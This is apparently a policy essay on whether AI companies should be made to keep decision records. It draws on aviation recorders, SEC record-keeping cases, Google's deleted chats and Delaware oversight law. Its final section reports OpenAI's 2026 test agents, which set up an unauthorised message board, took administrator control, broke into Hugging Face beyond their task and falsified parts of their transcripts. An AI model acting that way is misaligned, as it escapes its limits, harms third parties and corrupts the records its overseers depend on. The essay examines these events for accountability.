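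A necessity test of this kind would protect a decision record less than it first appears to. Memories of a launch are unreliable, so a record made at the time will often be the only good evidence of what people thought. Improving the record would also make it easier to show that a fair trial needs it.

The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, deplored the ruling. It quoted a warning from Annex 13 that disclosure is likely to make people reluctant to cooperate with investigators, and added that crews who feel threatened will talk less freely. The first judge had considered this argument but did not expect release to have a chilling effect on pilots, according to AHBL's *SCC hears case on production of on board CVR following TSB investigation*. In an earlier case about an Air France crash in Toronto, another judge did not believe that the chance of a court one day hearing the recording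 would lead professional pilots to hold back critical information and so endanger themselves and their passengers. Neither side had measurements. The judges' assumption that pilots would protect themselves by speaking up seems reasonable for anything urgent, but less convincing for an awkward remark about a colleague's tiredness.

### Protecting reports that people volunteer

Recorders run whether or not the crew cooperate. Aviation also depends on people reporting their own mistakes that nobody else noticed, and lawmakers have had to encourage them to do so.

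After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, investigators learned that another airline's crew had nearly crashed six weeks earlier because of the same misunderstanding. That airline had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

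The scheme now typically receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, up from a few thousand in its early years. Protection may explain some of the increase, but air traffic also grew, filing moved online, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes.

In 2001 Denmark's parliament required aviation staff to report incidents, promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment in most cases, and made it an offence not to report. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The duty and the protection were introduced together, so it is unclear from these figures how much either would have increased reporting alone.

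American law continues to add protections for safety information. Title 49 lets the NTSB withhold safety information that people volunteered outside an accident investigation, if it finds that disclosure would discourage them from volunteering more. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA issued an order in October 2026 protecting certain safety information that industry groups share.

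American hospitals have a comparable privilege under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a registered outside organisation, and lawyers generally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court. The hospital may not punish an employee for making such a report in good faith. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical chart or other original records, so a hospital cannot hide the facts of a case by sending them to the outside organisation. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations and that nearly all of those valued it, but this doesn't show that nurses and doctors report more mistakes because of the arrangement.

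Separating facts from analysis would be harder in a record of a company's decision. A tester's written objection is an opinion about a model, so a privilege might protect it. But it also records the fact that someone warned the company. If a court can't see the objection, the tester may feel safer writing it, but managers may also feel safer ignoring it.

### Where the comparison with companies fails

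After a plane crash, everyone knows the recording matters, and an outside agency takes the recorder. An AI company may take months to recognise that something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did with its AI agents in 2026, and by then even a 25-hour loop would have been overwritten many times. The San Francisco recording was lost within hours for the same reason. A duty on companies would need to specify which decisions must always be recorded and require companies to keep the records for years, because nobody can rely on recognising an accident in time.

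Pilots also share the danger. A first officer who keeps quiet about a mountain ahead will be in the crash too, which limits how much fear of disclosure can silence a crew. An employee who keeps quiet about a doubtful launch usually comes to no harm, and may lose a promotion by speaking up. Even good evidence that recorded pilots talk freely would therefore be a poor guide to the behavior of testers at a frontier AI developer, few of whom have a union to negotiate over what their employer may do with the recording.

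Finally, a cockpit recorder captures what pilots happen to say while they work, including remarks that seemed trivial at the time, but it misses whatever they both take for granted. A decision record can require the decision owner to explain a choice and answer an objection, which a recorder can't do, but the owner will write that answer with future readers in mind. A company could also tape its launch meetings. But while pilots have to talk in the cockpit because they fly the aircraft from there, managers can settle a launch over lunch, or invite a lawyer to the discussion and later claim that it was confidential legal advice.

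## How companies keep, avoid and destroy records under legal duties

A company's internal arguments can reach a courtroom even if no law required the company to record them. Discovery in an American civil suit covers emails, chat messages and drafts as well as formal papers. Much of this material stays between the parties under a confidentiality order, but what they use at trial usually becomes public, as some of OpenAI's internal documents have. Opposing lawyers don't have to wait a fixed period to see an employee's message that a model seems unsafe, and they want it in order to assign blame.

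### Preservation, missing evidence and legal advice

Companies may normally delete old files, and many do so on a schedule. But once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve whatever is likely to matter in that suit. Its lawyers usually send staff a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting. The duty covers only records relevant to that dispute, and it doesn't require anyone to create new ones. A developer facing a copyright claim over its training data must keep its records about the data, but the claim doesn't require it to keep records of a debate about whether the model could help someone make a virus.

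If electronic evidence disappears, a federal judge applies Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge asks whether the company should have kept the material, whether it took reasonable steps to do so, and whether the other side can get the same information elsewhere. If the loss hurt the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. Harsher sanctions require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and gross carelessness isn't enough. With that finding, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the missing material was unfavourable to the company (an "adverse inference") or may decide the case against it.

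Companies may also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers if the purpose was to get legal advice. This privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it, so an engineer can't hide a bad test result by emailing it to the legal department. The American Bar Association's *No, Adding an Attorney on an Email Does Not Automatically Make It Privileged* warns against a common misunderstanding. But a discussion about whether to launch a product often mixes legal advice with business, and the company is the first to judge which parts are legal advice. If a law required a decision record, the company would struggle to present the record itself as legal advice.

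### Bankers' text messages

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires some firms to keep records even when there is no lawsuit. Its Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep for at least three years the originals of business communications they receive and copies of those they send. Investment advisers have a similar but narrower duty, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains.

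The record-keeping rule predates smartphones, and by the late 2010s much of Wall Street's business had moved to WhatsApp and personal texts. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the futures markets regulator, according to *Off-Channel Enforcement*, a history by MirrorWeb, which sells archiving software. The SEC found that the offenders included senior supervisors who were supposed to enforce the bank's own ban on such messages. JPMorgan had also responded to SEC document requests in other investigations without searching employees' personal phones, so the missing records weakened investigations unrelated to record-keeping.

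Dozens of settlements followed, and on one day in August 2024 the SEC announced charges against 26 firms. Their penalties ranged from $400,000 to $50 million, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements*. Three firms that had reported themselves received large reductions and paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million. Finance Magnates reports that, by the SEC's count, the agency had brought 95 such actions since fiscal year 2022 and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties.

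The SEC gave that count while disowning the campaign. Paul Atkins, who became its chair in April 2025, accuses his predecessors of making policy through enforcement. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) interprets the agency as saying that it should measure its success by whether cases prevent or redress harm to investors. In the off-channel cases, the SEC did not need to show that anyone lost money, or even that the missing messages contained anything improper. This made the cases easy to win, but it also makes them look pointless to someone who cares mainly about fraud.

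The duty has not changed. Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes a case in which a firm argued that the rule gave it no fair warning and that the whole industry behaved the same way. The court rejected both arguments, replying that "as of now, the rules say what they say". Experts told Jarvis (2025), in *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, that the sweep had improved firms' record-keeping and that the pressure to comply remained even without the prospect of large fines. That is plausible, though people who advise on compliance have some interest in believing it. The SEC has also lost records of its own. In September 2025 its inspector general reported that the agency had lost nearly a year of texts belonging to Gary Gensler, who chaired it during most of the sweep, after an automated policy wiped his phone.

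A rule like 17a-4 would apply to AI researchers who used Signal to argue about a launch and let the messages expire, but it wouldn't produce a decision record. A bank must keep a trader's messages about business, including any personal remarks in them, but nobody has to explain why the bank took a position or who thought it unwise. If the trader phones a colleague instead, the rule generally doesn't require the bank to keep any record of the call. None of these accounts measures how many conversations moved from WhatsApp to the telephone.

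### Google's disappearing chats

Google trains some of the most capable AI models, so its handling of evidence in antitrust cases is a fairly direct guide to how a frontier AI developer may treat records that could hurt it. In 2008, while regulators were examining an advertising deal with Yahoo, Google warned staff to be careful about what they wrote and set its internal chats to disappear by default. When it faced antitrust suits more than a decade later, it still deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. Google told employees under a litigation hold to turn history on for relevant conversations, and let each of them decide which ones were relevant.

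Many employees did the opposite. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reproduces messages from the government's court filings in which staff ask one another to turn chat history off before discussing something sensitive. These requests survived because the history was still on when people made them. The Justice Department (2023) argued that Google had broken its duty to preserve evidence for nearly four years, from May 2019, when it reasonably expected a suit, until February 2023. Google then began saving all chats for employees under a legal hold, but it already faced a motion for sanctions.

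The Justice Department also alleged, in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022), that Google had taught employees to hide ordinary business documents by involving lawyers. In an example quoted by the American Bar Association, a product director asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread" to make it privileged. Often the lawyer never replied. Google had withheld about 16,000 such emails, and a second review of a sample of 210 removed the privilege label from 12% of them. If the rest were similar, Google had wrongly withheld about 1,920 emails. The judge ordered Google to re-examine them all with the same care, as Proskauer's *The Sound of Silent Attorneys* recounts.

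Three federal judges considered the missing chats. James Donato heard the suit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought over Google's app store. Amit Mehta heard the government's case about search, and Leonie Brinkema heard its case about advertising technology.

| Case | What the judge concluded | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| App store (Donato, 2023) | Google meant to keep the chats out of the litigation | Google paid some of Epic's legal fees, and jurors could draw an adverse inference |
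| Search (Mehta, 2024) | Google went to startling lengths to avoid a paper trail | No sanction, because it would not have changed the verdict |
| Advertising technology (Brinkema, 2025) | Google systematically disregarded the rules on evidence and misused privilege | No sanction, because the surviving evidence was enough |

Judge Donato was the angriest, speaking of a "frontal assault on the administration of justice", as Albarazi (2023) reported in *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends*. In a later order, the Northern District of California (2024) described an understanding within Google that staff should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation. But even Donato did not give the strongest instruction available. In the *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023), he told jurors that they "may infer" the deleted chats would have hurt Google, but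 did not require them to. They found for Epic, though it is not publicly known how much the chats contributed.

Google lost all three cases on liability, so the judges could treat the missing messages as nearly irrelevant. That makes sense in a trial, which decides whether the company broke the law. A reviewer who wanted to know why Google's managers chose as they did, and who objected, would be poorly served, because an adverse inference can help someone win damages but can't recover what the messages said. Judge Mehta warned that Google might not be so lucky next time. Advertisers suing in New York have since asked for an adverse inference of their own, according to MLex's *Advertisers ask US judge to place adverse inference on Google* (2025).

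In May 2026, a Delaware judge imposed sanctions over lost Signal messages in a suit about a wrestling company's merger, according to *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages* (Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues, 2026).

### When silence in the minutes hurts directors

In most litigation, a doubt that nobody wrote down can't be used against anyone. Delaware company law partly reverses this. It governs OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, and most other large American corporations.

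Directors of Delaware corporations must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's main legal and safety risks. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders who sue over it usually lose, but before suing they can inspect some of the company's books and records under Section 220 of the state's corporation law and use what they find to support a complaint.

A shareholder of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, did this after a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and closed its plants. Food inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems for years. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for receiving reports on food safety, and its minutes contained no discussion of the repeated positive listeria tests, according to Midpage's *Marchand v. Barnhill*. A lower court dismissed the suit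 because Blue Bell had safety systems and, in the court's view, the shareholder was only complaining that they had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2019. Managers ran those systems, but nothing in the records suggested that the board had its own system for overseeing food safety.

At this early stage, a judge accepts the complaint's factual allegations and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour, so the ruling did not establish that the directors had ignored food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's reasoning that if a judge can infer that a board made no effort to stay informed about an "intrinsically critical" issue, the judge can also infer bad faith. The shareholder had already inspected the minutes, and the lack of any recorded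 discussion of food safety was enough to suggest that none had taken place. The directors would have been in the same position if they had discussed listeria informally and kept no record.

Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) explains that Delaware courts had sometimes let shareholders read emails and even text messages as well as minutes, especially where a board had done its business informally. In March 2025 the state limited shareholders who give a proper reason to a fixed list of documents, which Perkins Coie set out. The list includes the minutes of the board and its committees and the materials those bodies received in connection with their decisions, but not emails between executives.

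A court can order a company to produce records beyond the list in two situations. The first, described in Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025), is when the company lacks certain formal records, including board minutes. Morris James add that the court may then order the company to produce their "functional" equivalents. If directors approved a merger by email and kept no minutes, for example, the company may have to produce the emails. The second is when the shareholder has a compelling need for a specific record and can prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is essential. Cooley's lawyers wonder whether judges will apply this exception so generously that the list no longer limits what shareholders can obtain.

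The amendment gives a board a strong reason to keep minutes, since they help keep emails out of shareholders' hands, but much less reason to make those minutes informative. Suppose an AI company's directors spend an hour arguing about a launch, and the minutes report only that the board "discussed safety risks and approved the release". That sentence helps defend the directors against a claim like the one in *Marchand*, and it gives the company the formal record relevant to the first exception. Shareholders are also less likely than before 2025 to obtain emails showing how much the minutes left out, so boards can benefit from minutes that prove a discussion took place but omit most of its content.

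The amendment also lets a company restrict how a shareholder uses or passes on the documents, according to Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025), one of whom helped to draft it. The company may also insist that everything it handed over counts as part of any later complaint, so that the judge can read a damaging line in context. These protections make it safer to keep candid minutes, though a company's lawyers may still advise against it. If the suit survives, the shareholder's lawyers can ask for the emails after all, through ordinary discovery.

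Delaware's rules also concern the board, but managers make most of the choices a decision record would cover. A safety team's objection reaches the minutes only if someone takes it to the directors. Shareholders can inspect the materials a board receives before a decision, so a cautious executive may prefer to brief the directors orally or send them a summary that omits the objection.

### Making a private company write down its reasons

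A government can order its own officials to document their decisions because they work for it, but a private company can question the state's authority to make it record its reasoning. In the United States, that authority depends on whether the state wants the company to write a record, hand it over or publish it.

Corporations have no right against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), which Grogan (1988) discusses in *Fifth Amendment -- The Act of Production Privilege*, the Supreme Court held that a man who ran a one-person corporation had to produce its documents even though they might incriminate him. Neither a developer nor the employee who keeps its decision records could therefore use this right to withhold them from a grand jury.

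Individuals who keep records for themselves have more protection, but they can lose it for records that the law requires. The Supreme Court created this required-records exception in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), when it ruled against a fruit wholesaler who had kept sales records under wartime price controls. Justice Felix Frankfurter warned in dissent that the ruling would let Congress turn almost any private paper into a public record by requiring people to keep it. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual* lists three conditions for the exception: the state's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind that the regulated party would ordinarily keep, and they must have "public aspects" that make them comparable to public documents. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, has applied the exception to records of foreign bank accounts.

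A record of dissent meets these conditions less clearly than a ledger of fruit sales, because companies don't ordinarily write down why they overruled an engineer. The company still couldn't withhold its own files, since corporations can't claim the right against self-incrimination. But the difference could matter to the decision owner, who might object to being forced to write a statement that a prosecutor could later use. Limiting the use of entries against the person who wrote them would reduce the problem but somewhat weaken accountability.

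Inspection raises a separate constitutional question. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show those records to police on demand. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the records on demand because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records. An AI law could similarly require a company to keep decision records and let it contest each demand to see them.

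Trade secrets also limit publication much more than they limit record-keeping. Publishing an account of why a company trained a model may reveal its methods and costs to competitors, but keeping that account in the company's own files does not. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. It owed none for data that Monsanto submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A legislature that wants to publish parts of a decision record should therefore say so before companies submit the record, and should leave technical secrets out of the public part.

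### The compelled-speech objection

The hardest objection is that forcing companies to write records violates their First Amendment right not to speak. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has applied that right to a document that the public would never have seen.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required online businesses to write a report on each service that children were likely to use. The businesses had to consider eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", and to plan how to reduce any risk before children got access. The state could ask for the reports but had to keep them confidential. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith held for a unanimous panel that the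 requirement was probably unconstitutional.

California argued that the First Amendment didn't apply to the reports because they were confidential. Judge Smith replied that requiring businesses to write them was already compelled speech, and that the amendment can apply even when only the government will read the result. He accepted that confidentiality lightened the burden on businesses, but it also made the reports less useful for informing the public, which weakened the case for requiring them. Requiring companies to keep records without publishing them answers most worries about trade secrets, but doesn't settle the First Amendment objection.

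How strictly a court reviews such a law depends on what the law makes people say. A state can fairly easily compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Other commercial speech gets more protection, and opinions on controversial subjects get the most. To compel those, the state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Judge Smith put California's reports in this last group because a business could not assess the risk of harmful content without deciding which content was harmful. In the state's own example, a child researching eating disorders for school might be shown more material about them, and the business would have to say whether that material was dangerous. The business then had to limit access to whatever it judged harmful, which in his view made it a censor for the state.

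Eric Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, argued in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that the decision threatened other laws requiring businesses to assess risks, including laws on AI. That is possible, but Judge Smith distinguished California's separate duty to report numbers of privacy requests, and wrote that making businesses measure and disclose some other risks of their services "might not create a problem". He also declined to decide whether a narrower report, on design features or data collection alone, would survive. The ruling was preliminary, and in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit noted that the ban on enforcing the report requirement was still in force but not at issue in the new appeal.

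American law already makes some companies document their responses to safety warnings. Since 1992, federal workplace rules have required plants that handle highly dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, resolve the analysts' recommendations and document each resolution. The plants must keep these records for as long as the process runs. This is close to a duty to answer dissent in writing, but it covers fires, explosions and toxic leaks, not harm from ideas that people might read.

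A record of whether an AI agent could break out of its test environment resembles the chemical plant's analysis. A record of whether a chatbot's answers might mislead voters is much closer to California's reports on children, particularly if a court decides that the answers are themselves protected speech. The wording of the duty also matters, because it can require facts or opinions. The date, the test results, the decision owner's name and a copy of any objection staff had already written are facts about what happened. Explaining why the objection was wrong requires an opinion, and neither the Ninth Circuit's ruling nor the chemical-safety rules settle whether a state may demand one from an AI developer.

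## Reconstructing two episodes at OpenAI, from 2023 and 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and five days later it agreed to take him back. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff restarted a test of AI agents after a security breach, and within a week the agents had attacked another company. No law required a decision record in either case. Outsiders have still learned a good deal about both, but when they don't know the reason for a decision, they often can't tell whether it is in an unpublished record or was never written down.

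### The board's brief reason

The board announced on a Friday that Altman was out and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would stand in for him, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The board explained that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which had hindered their work. It gave no examples.

Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who did not work there. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chair and resigned from the company the same day. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave. By Monday Sutskever had said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return and to a new board, on which only D'Angelo kept a seat.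 The board published no reasons for that decision either. At the end of the following week, Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, still wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman.

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the conclusions but not the evidence behind them. According to the summary, the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require it to. The directors had lost trust in him and had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer. They had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

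This summary is the closest thing to a set of findings from the episode, and it is hard to reconcile with what some of the people involved have alleged. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review by the company's safety board. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had not told Altman that.

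The summary and the allegations could both be right. If the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had misled them, a lawyer might classify the reason as a loss of trust even if the alleged deception was about safety. The interviews would probably show how WilmerHale dealt with this, but OpenAI has not published them.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

The most detailed evidence about the removal came from a lawsuit about something else. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a money-making business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. The transcript became public about a month later, almost two years after the removal.

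Sutskever testified that he sent a 52-page memo, with screenshots, to the three directors who did not work at OpenAI. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and recommended dismissing him. He sent his memos by disappearing email because he was afraid they would leak. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. By the time he testified, he thought he had relied too much on second-hand knowledge.

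So the main known written case for dismissing the head of a frontier AI developer was an off-channel communication. Sutskever sent the memo by a method meant to leave no copy, but one survived and became an exhibit in the lawsuit. He did not send it to Altman, so it contains no reply, and a reader can't tell which accusations Altman would have disputed or explained.

The testimony also revealed that, right after the removal, the directors considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. CTech describes the testimony as the first confirmation of this under oath. The option would have interested OpenAI's employees and investors a great deal.

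Sutskever's testimony is good evidence of what he wrote and believed in 2023, but it does not establish that Altman lied, and the trial did not settle that question. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, an advisory jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed his claims, so the case ended "without reaching the merits", in the words of The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. A verdict on the merits would have concerned what OpenAI owed Musk, so even that might have left the reasons for Altman's removal in 2023 unresolved.

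The suit also exposed private notes by Brockman. In November 2017, when the founders were arguing with Musk about OpenAI's future, Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because it would have been a lie if they were setting up a company three months later. The judge quoted his notes in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. OpenAI objected that Musk's side had taken passages like this one out of context.

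During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general to revisit the deal that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit business. The coalition cited new evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the 2026 attack

The agents in the second episode were taking a test of hacking ability. They were supposed to work separately, but they set up an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems and used it to cooperate. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, without being told to, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble several times and had let the work continue. Most of what is known about those decisions comes from a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging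 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Not stated | Which team it was, what it concluded and whom it told |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | Who gave the advice, who received it, the reasons, any disagreement |
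| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July | Who approved the restart, what they knew about May and June, any objection |
| 19–20 July | Responders traced another alert to the tests, then found links to Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Why nobody made the connection sooner |

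The advice of 27 June may be the most important entry in this table, but it is easy to miss. It appears in only one sentence of the technical report. The list of key events at the end of that report skips from 26 to 29 June, and the summary's timeline skips from 26 June to 4 July.

The advice also complicates the account that Rosenbacke and colleagues take from a United Nations panel, in which engineers did not understand the significance of the May traffic until July. Responders had recognised by 27 June that agents were using a message board. At least two groups of staff had therefore seen the board before the breach, but OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the breach on 5 July did not know it existed.

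The on-call staff may have had a good reason for their advice. Agents in a hacking test are expected to set off alarms, so a responder who traced an alarm to such a test might reasonably have worried less. The staff may also have doubted that they had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered a faster response. That is probably true, but OpenAI's statement doesn't show how the signals looked to someone on call in June.

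The restart is a clearer case, because somebody must have decided on it. Staff had just discovered a serious breach, and the tests resumed two days after they opened the incident. They had blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Rebuilding the service had also wiped the message board, though staff did not realise its importance, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. In its accounts, OpenAI does not name whoever approved the restart or mention anyone who wanted a longer pause, though perhaps nobody did.

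OpenAI has promised to "clarify decision rights" for incidents like this one, including the right to pause work and the right to approve its restoration, which suggests that responsibility was unclear at the time. Teams alerted to a severe warning are also now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively rule the warning a false alarm within 30 minutes. They therefore need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI's description of the new rule does not require anyone to write down the reason for continuing.

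### What outside investigators could examine

Disclosure was much faster than in 2023, mainly because the agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face revealed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. AI executives at other companies demanded more detail, and by 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The public did not learn of the internal team's sighting in late May until about three months after it happened.

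The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of a coalition of states on 4 August. The states demanded that the company preserve all potentially relevant documents and communications, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They also wanted employees protected from retaliation. But the letter came ten weeks after the sighting in May, too late to preserve any of the engineers' messages about it that had already expired.

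OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). (Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman has since committed OpenAI to giving outside evaluators permanent access.) The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. But agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

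Outsiders can read in those transcripts how an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and joined in anyway. They have no comparable record of why someone advised on 27 June that the test could continue.

The investigation was not meant to fill that gap. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The May events and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The advice of 27 June fell within the period, but the investigators' purpose was to study the agents.

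OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the METR report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. This resembles the chilling effect, but here the reviewers softened their own words.

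The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was another step removed, as its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the immediate lesson as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", but does not identify who overlooked them. The panel was more worried that current training can give agents goals of their own.

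Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They have a point, but the panel could hardly have analysed the managers' choices in depth, because its sources describe the agents' behaviour hour by hour and cover the restart in a sentence or two.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish traces showing what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The traces would help outsiders check a company's account of its agents, but they would not show why the staff let a test continue.

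### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power than any of these reviewers to make OpenAI hand over records. He served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, announced in his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, OpenAI left out more than 50. Those may all have been trivial, but outsiders can't yet see how OpenAI decided which incidents to disclose.

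The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before it. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI's response has been extensive and transparent.

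If the on-call staff understood on 27 June that the agents had escaped their restrictions and let them continue, they ignored a known risk. If they thought they were watching a normal hacking test, they missed the escape, and better training or clearer alerts might have prevented that mistake. A few sentences written that day about what they believed was happening could have shown which it was.

The two sides also differ about who noticed first. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation that led it to Hugging Face. It should be possible to settle that dispute by checking computer logs.

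OpenAI did volunteer two facts that count against it, the sighting in May and the advice in June. But its report on its own accident has no special protection from use in court, unlike the NTSB's reports on plane crashes. Within three months, the company was defending a lawsuit over the events in the report. Its next report may be less forthcoming as a result. OpenAI also hired some of its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, which may let it claim that some of the experts' work is confidential legal advice.

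### The missing entries

A duty to record decisions about training, using and releasing AI systems would have covered the alleged exemption of GPT-4 Turbo from safety review, though not the dismissal of a chief executive. If OpenAI had been required to record who excused the model, on what grounds and when, Murati could have looked up the entry instead of asking the company's lawyer, and the directors could have checked the story before relying on it. The entry would also have cleared Altman if he had been telling the truth.

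A broader duty that covered the board would have put on record each director's reasons, the evidence they had checked, the alternatives and Altman's reply. But Sutskever probably wouldn't have put his memo into such a record. He wanted to keep the discussions from Altman until the directors had acted, and he feared leaks even from a handful of readers. An employee who wants to accuse the chief executive needs a record custodian whom the chief executive can't overrule.

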